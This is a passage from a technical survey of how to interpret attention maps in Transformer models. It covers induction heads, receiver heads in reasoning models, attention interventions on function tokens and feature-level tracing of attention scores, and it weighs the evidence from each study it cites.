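Huang and colleagues then blocked all cross-attention to the steps up, which lowered accuracy by only 1.5% according to an earlier account, *From Black Box to Bijection* (Huang, Jackson and Lee, 2025). This confirms that the faint weights there hardly matter, but blocking the positions that do receive attention would be a harder test. A simple classifier could also predict the level of each position from the encoder's states with 84% accuracy. That makes it plausible that the decoder uses the levels, though Sharma and colleagues found that removing directions that encoded depth from their network's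 final states had little effect.

The encoder's self-attention maps had boxes. Huang and colleagues attribute these partly to the input, which consists only of 0s and 1s, and partly to the position codes. Neighbouring positions have similar learned codes, so within a short stretch the attention varies mainly with whether the step is a 0 or a 1. A run of equal steps therefore forms a box, much as similar frames did in the six-frame example. The new algorithm came from the cross-attention, not from these boxes.

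### Checking the algorithm

Huang and colleagues call their algorithm the scaffolding map. It starts at the peaks, where a 1 is followed by a 0. In the example, these are positions 4 and 2, both at level 2, and reading them from right to left gives 11. Two walkers then leave each peak, one down the slope on each side. At level 1, the walkers are at positions 5, 3 and 1, which gives 001. At level 0, only position 6 remains, which gives 0. Joining these digits gives 110010 again.

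A walker drops one level per round, so the procedure amounts to writing out the steps from the highest level to the lowest, and from right to left within each level. This is close to an older method called the sweep map, and the researchers acknowledge in their 2025 account that the attention patterns resembled it. Their knowledge of the subject therefore helped them interpret the attention map.

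The algorithm provably gives the right result for paths of every length, although the network was trained only on paths with 26 steps. The proof compares it with the older algorithm level by level. Each step down closes a step up, its partner, and ends at the level where its partner began. Pairs at the same level never overlap, so replacing each step down with its partner leaves the order unchanged. Both algorithms therefore write the same symbols in the same order.

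The reading succeeded because it led to an algorithm that anyone can check without looking at the attention map. If the researchers had misread the map, the algorithm would probably have failed on some small path. A statement such as "the encoder organises the trial into chunks" can't be checked in this way until someone specifies where the chunks begin and what follows from them.

However, the proof shows only that the algorithm computes the zeta map, not that the network runs it. The older algorithm gives the same results, so correct output can't distinguish between them. The scaffolding map also differs from the decoder's attention, because it starts at steps up and visits every one of them, while the decoder gives them no attention. Huang and colleagues say the network seems to implement a "fuzzy" version of the algorithm, and that small networks trained from different random weights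 may find other solutions.

One could test this reading of the network by changing the encoder's state at one position so that its level appears one higher. If position 3 in the example appeared to be at level 2, the rule would give 101010 instead of 110010. If the network made that particular mistake, that would be good evidence that it sorts steps by level.

Another approach is to derive a program from the network itself. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated small Transformers into a programming language that mirrors their operations, removing parts that made little difference and replacing others with simple standard steps. They accepted a program as faithful only if, on at least 90% of inputs, it made the same predictions as the network at every position that training had covered. The method often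 produced short programs, including one that counts brackets, for networks that also worked on longer inputs than those in training, but it failed for networks that did not.

More than one program may pass such a test for the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several algorithms could fit the same network, even when they used interventions to test the fit.

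## Language models that copy text and return to earlier sentences

Researchers have tied one attention pattern in language models, a shifted diagonal that appears when text repeats, to heads that find an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it. Intervening on these heads, or on the pattern itself, changes what the models can do. Reasoning models, which write out a long solution before they answer, also have heads that repeatedly attend to a few earlier sentences. There is much weaker evidence that the models' answers depend on this attention, and researchers set the sentence boundaries.

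### Induction heads

Suppose a text begins A B C A B, where the letters stand for any tokens. A sensible guess for the next token is C. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found heads that make this guess in small language models with two attention layers and no feed-forward networks. They called them induction heads. The guess takes two steps:

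1. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the one before it and adds a record of that token to the state. This is a previous-token head.
2. The induction head, in the second layer, compares the current token with these records. It attends to the position whose record matches, and raises the probability of the token there.

```
position                  1   2   3   4   5
token                     A   B   C   A   B
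record of previous token  -   A   B   C   A
induction head looks at   -   -   -   2   3
so it predicts            -   -   -   B   C
```

At position 5 the token is B. Position 3 holds a record that the previous token was B, so the head attends to position 3 and predicts C. On the map, the heavy cells in rows 4 and 5 form a line parallel to the diagonal, two columns to its left. This distance depends on how far apart the two copies are, whereas a line made by position codes stays at the same distance in every text. If there is no earlier copy, the head attends to the start token and does almost nothing.

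The pattern also appeared when Elhage and colleagues gave a model random tokens repeated three times, so it doesn't depend on grammar or familiar phrases.

The induction head's map is informative, but the previous-token head's map is easy to misread. In this mechanism, the previous-token head determines where the induction head attends, but its map shows a line one column from the diagonal, which looks like the pattern of a head that gathers local context. Elhage and colleagues point out that a gradient-based saliency map could miss this role too. When the induction head puts nearly all its weight on C, a small change to the key there hardly alters the weight. The saliency map then assigns little importance to the B before it, even though that B determined where the head attended.

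Several heads can also record the previous token together. In the model studied in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), one head puts most of its attention weight on the previous token, but many others also put a substantial share there. One pair of components, in the query and key matrices, appears to contribute to this behaviour in more than one head.

### Where to look and what to write

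Elhage and colleagues separate the calculation in a head into two parts. If x_i is the state at position i, written as a row of numbers, and we leave out the scaling by √d, then

$$s_{ij}=x_i\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,x_j^{\top}\qquad\qquad o_i=\sum_j\alpha_{ij}\,x_j\,W_VW_O$$

The product $W_QW_K^{\top}$ determines the scores s_ij and, through them, the attention weights α_ij. The product $W_VW_O$ determines what the head adds to the state at position i. The two products share no parameters, and the attention map shows only the result of the first. Reversing the sign of $W_VW_O$ in an induction head would leave its map for A B C A B unchanged, but the head would now make C less likely.

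Because of this separation, the attending token affects how strongly a head writes information about another token, but not which information it writes. This causes errors in models with a single attention layer. A head that attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at" can help predict "keep in mind" and "keep at bay", but it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". The map would correctly show that "in" attends to "keep", but not which words the head promotes.

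Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore require two properties before they call something an induction head, and test both on repeated random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier copy (prefix matching), and it must raise the probability of that token (copying). They give scores for three heads in a model with 13 billion parameters:

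| Head | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|
| Copies text literally | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Helps with translation | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches abstract patterns | 0.94 | 0.69 |

The translation head looks more like an induction head than the literal copier does, judging by the attention maps alone. When an English sentence is followed by its French and German versions, the translation head attends to the earlier word that matches the meaning of the next word. Its map shows a shifted diagonal that becomes irregular where the word order differs. The head doesn't always raise the probability of the right translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues suspect that later layers complete the translation.

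Prefix matching can appear in models whose training does not reward copying from the context. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes one such model, in which prefix matching was weaker. The researchers also took the output of a layer with previous-token heads from a partly trained model and inserted it into a model with random weights. The highest prefix-matching score among the later, untrained heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122. Some of the heads that responded were among the strongest prefix matchers at the end of training, so the random starting weights may partly determine which heads develop the pattern. A score of 0.122 is still low and does not establish that induction heads exist before training.

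### Removing the heads and blocking the pattern

Olsson and colleagues studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the difference in prediction error between the 500th token and the 50th. In most of their models the difference was about 0.4 in natural-log units, so the correct token's probability was typically about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

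Most of this improvement happened during a short period early in training, as the induction heads formed. The timing could be a coincidence, since the model might have learned several things at once. To test this, the researchers changed the design so that each token's key could include part of the previous token's key, which lets a single layer do induction. With this change, one-layer models also showed the sudden improvement, which they normally lack.

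The strongest evidence comes from removing heads. In small models without feed-forward networks, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads. In small models with feed-forward networks, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers consider the evidence that these heads are the main cause only suggestive. They had no removal results for their large models.

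*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) extended the test to larger language models and to tasks that a model must learn from a few examples in its prompt. Removing 1% of the heads, chosen for their induction behaviour, substantially reduced the benefit of the examples. When the researchers left the heads in place and blocked only their induction pattern, performance fell to about the same level.

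This second result is more direct evidence about the map than the results of removing whole heads, and none of the studies of boxes in speech encoders includes a comparable experiment. As in the bracket experiments, though, some of the damage could come from the attention weight that shifts elsewhere when attention is blocked.

### Reasoning models that return to earlier sentences

An induction head attends to a single earlier token, but Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, looked for attention to whole earlier sentences. They studied a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen trained on the outputs of DeepSeek R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and collected one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The 20 solutions averaged 144 sentences.

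For each head, they reduced the token map to a sentence map and looked for concentrated attention:

1. They averaged the attention weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences. An average, unlike a sum, does not automatically favour long sentences.
2. They gave each sentence a score, its average attention from later sentences at least four places away.
3. They computed the kurtosis of these scores, which is high when a few values lie far from the rest.

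They call the heads with the highest kurtosis receiver heads. If one sentence in 100 stands out and the rest score the same, the kurtosis is about 98. If ten stand out equally, it is about 8. Kurtosis doesn't depend on scale, so in this idealised case a sentence with 10% more attention than the others gives the same value as one with ten times as much. High kurtosis identifies heads that favour a few sentences, but it doesn't measure how much of their attention those sentences receive.

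Each head's kurtosis was fairly consistent across problems, with a correlation of 0.67 between one half of the problems and the other. The 16 strongest receiver heads also tended to favour the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between pairs of heads. But the figure for randomly chosen heads was 0.45, so much of this agreement is not specific to receiver heads.

Position may account for some of it. A sentence late in the solution shares attention with more earlier sentences, which lowers its score. It is also closer on average to the sentences that follow it, which raises the score. Bogdan and colleagues describe both effects and found no sign that they invalidate the results, but they corrected for them only by leaving out the nearest sentences.

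### Whether the returned-to sentences matter

Bogdan and colleagues compared the attention scores with two interventions. In the first, resampling, they had the model continue the solution 100 times with a sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a replacement. They kept the continuations in which the replacement had a different meaning and measured how much the final answers changed. They used the same continuations to estimate whether a sentence made particular later sentences more or less likely.

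The other intervention leaves the text unchanged but blocks all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, and measures how much the model's predictions change in each later sentence. The table gives rank correlations averaged over the 20 solutions.

| Comparison | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Receiver-head attention and blocking | 0.19 | 0.10 to 0.28 |
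| Blocking and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Blocking and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

The relation between attention and importance is consistent but weak. Some of the weakness may come from the two interventions, which agree with each other no better than attention agrees with either. They also measure different effects. Suppose a plan leads the model to write out a calculation, and the answer follows from the calculation. Replacing the plan can change everything after it, but blocking attention to the plan may have little effect because the model can still attend to the calculation.

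Attention and resampling also give different results for sentences that check earlier work. Receiver heads attended more to these sentences, as they did to sentences that state a plan or express doubt. Resampling plans and expressions of doubt had large effects, but resampling checks had small ones. A sentence can therefore receive a lot of attention without changing the answer much.

Bogdan and colleagues tested the heads by removing them and running the model on 32 problems. As a control, they removed the same number of other heads from the same layers.

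| Heads removed, out of 1,920 | Receiver heads | Other heads |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% correct | 64.1% correct |
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads removed, the difference between removing receiver heads and removing other heads was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but removing other heads still caused a drop about three quarters as large. Removing over a quarter of a model's heads does a lot of damage whichever heads they are, and the extra ten points could come from anything else that receiver heads do. Blocking only the receiver heads' attention to the sentences they attend to most, as the 2024 study did for induction, would test the pattern more directly.

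### Reuse without evidence of borders

In one example of this reuse, the problem is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first calculates 20, from five digits of four bits each. It then proposes a check, converts the number to decimal, and gets 19 bits, and it eventually attributes the difference to a leading zero. Blocking attention to the sentence that proposes the check strongly affected the sentence that states the new result, 31 sentences later, and the one that explains the difference, 54 sentences later.

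Bogdan and colleagues say that receiver heads divide the solution into "seemingly meaningful chunks". But they split the text into sentences before computing any scores, and drew the larger chunks around the sentences with the most attention. Their result is evidence that the model reuses certain stretches of text, but it can't show that the model found their borders. Inferring segments from reuse by the two decoders in the brain implant study has the same weakness.

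Averaging attention over a sentence hides which words receive it. All the extra attention might fall on one word, such as "Wait", or on the full stop, where the model could have stored a summary, and the sentence's average would be high in both cases. To look for borders, one would have to check in the token map whether attention rises and falls more sharply at the edges of sentences than elsewhere.

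### Moving attention to function words

Punctuation and small words could also matter because they act as relays, holding information from nearby words for later tokens to use. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) tested this idea for articles, prepositions and punctuation marks. If it is right, more attention to these function tokens might help a model use its context. Dangal and Shakya added a constant of up to 2 to the score of every function token, before the softmax, in all layers and heads.

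At the largest setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by between 16% and 24% in relative terms. The absolute increases were small, for example from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a language model from Meta.

The extra attention had no significant benefit in GPT-2 or Llama-3.2-1B. In OPT-1.3B, it led to a gain of 2.8 percentage points at a distance of 15 tokens and a loss of 1.5 points at 40, which roughly cancelled out overall. Llama-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but that result comes from only two runs. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes a model's behavior rather than controlling it.

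The experiment is too weak to support that conclusion. It measured the shift in attention only at a distance of five tokens, although many of the null results concern distances of 40 or more. The shift is also suspiciously small. If function tokens held 40% of a row's weight, adding 2 to their scores should roughly double their share, to 83%. Later layers may have counteracted the change, or the average may include other tokens, since the starting value for OPT equals the average the paper reports for all tokens at that distance.

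It is also unclear what the experiment measured. The paper reports the effects as changes in "degradation", and its only formula for degradation describes how attention falls with distance. If the experiment measured that fall, it provides little evidence about the models' predictions.

In a separate retrieval test, which had a clearer outcome, the models read several invented facts and then had to pick the right name out of four. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded 84.0% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya treat this as evidence against a role for attention, but attention fell off faster in the Llama model, so we would expect it to score lower if distant attention mattered. Their stronger evidence is that both models did better at longer distances, where average attention was lower. However, changing the distance also changed the spacing between the facts.

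Even a clear null result would apply only to pushing every head equally in models of at most 3.2 billion parameters. Average attention can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour even when a few heads, such as induction heads, are essential to it.

### Tracing why a head attends

Newer methods try to explain individual cells of an attention map. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, start by writing each state as a sum of features, directions that stand for recognisable properties such as "this is a first name". A separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns these features from the model's states. If feature m has strength a_m and direction f_m at the position that looks, and feature n has strength b_n and direction g_n at the position it looks at, the attention score is

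$$s=\sum_{m}\sum_{n}a_m b_n\,\big(f_m\,W_QW_K^{\top}\,g_n^{\top}\big)+\text{terms for the bias and the unexplained remainder}$$

Each term measures how much one pair of features raised or lowered the score. Sorting the terms by size gives a list of reasons why the head attended there.

One of their examples is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, completes with "Sally". The calculation might go as follows, with invented numbers:

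| Feature of the second "Aunt" | Feature of "Sally" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| A name should follow | Is a name | +2 |
| An aunt's name should follow | Is an aunt's name | +3 |
| All other pairs | | −1 |
| Total | | 4 |

If "sad" has a score of 1, the softmax gives "Sally" e³ (about 20) times as much weight as "sad". Without the feature "is an aunt's name", the two words would get equal weight.

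A heat map shows only that "Aunt" attends to "Sally". The head might be attending to whatever followed the last "Aunt", to any name, or to the name of an aunt. Kamath and colleagues found that the relevant heads combined a search for names in general with one for the names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads had carried the information that the previous token was "Aunt" to "Sally", much like the previous-token records in the A B C example.

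They tested this account by removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally", but only where the chosen heads computed their attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this result, they had to change roughly 3% to 10% of all heads, perhaps because other heads attend to "Sally" when the first ones stop. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, changing fewer than half as many heads was enough.

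The method also estimates what each head passes on, which the attention map does not show. For a pair of features at two positions, it multiplies the attention weight by how strongly $W_VW_O$ maps one feature to the other.

In another example, a model is asked whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and pass on a signal that the statement is plausible. Others attend to the same word when the colour doesn't fit, and pass on a signal that something is wrong. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side (the position attending to "banana"), attention shifted between the two groups and the answer changed from yes to no. A heatmap would show both groups attending to "banana", but not the different signals they pass on.

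The method explains a token's attention score, but its attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, so a position can get the most weight because something lowered the other scores. Kamath and colleagues can list the negative terms that lower those scores but have no automatic way to find the important ones. With rotary position codes, part of the score comes from distance, which is not in the features. The features can also leave a large remainder unexplained, and in one example this stopped the researchers from tracing the calculation further back.

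Another difficulty is the number of feature pairs, since an attention score can depend on many small terms. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) adds that the features that matter most for a head's output need not be the ones that set its attention score, so a short list of features chosen to explain one can mislead about the other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a few directions in the queries and keys that produce high scores when they line up.

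Another approach is to change the model so that there is less to explain. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) continues a model's training to make its attention sparse, then traces the remaining connections. In an example about opposites, a few heads attend to a position that represents "large" and convert that representation into "small". The attention map shows where the heads attend but not how they change the information, so someone who assumed they were copying would predict the wrong word.
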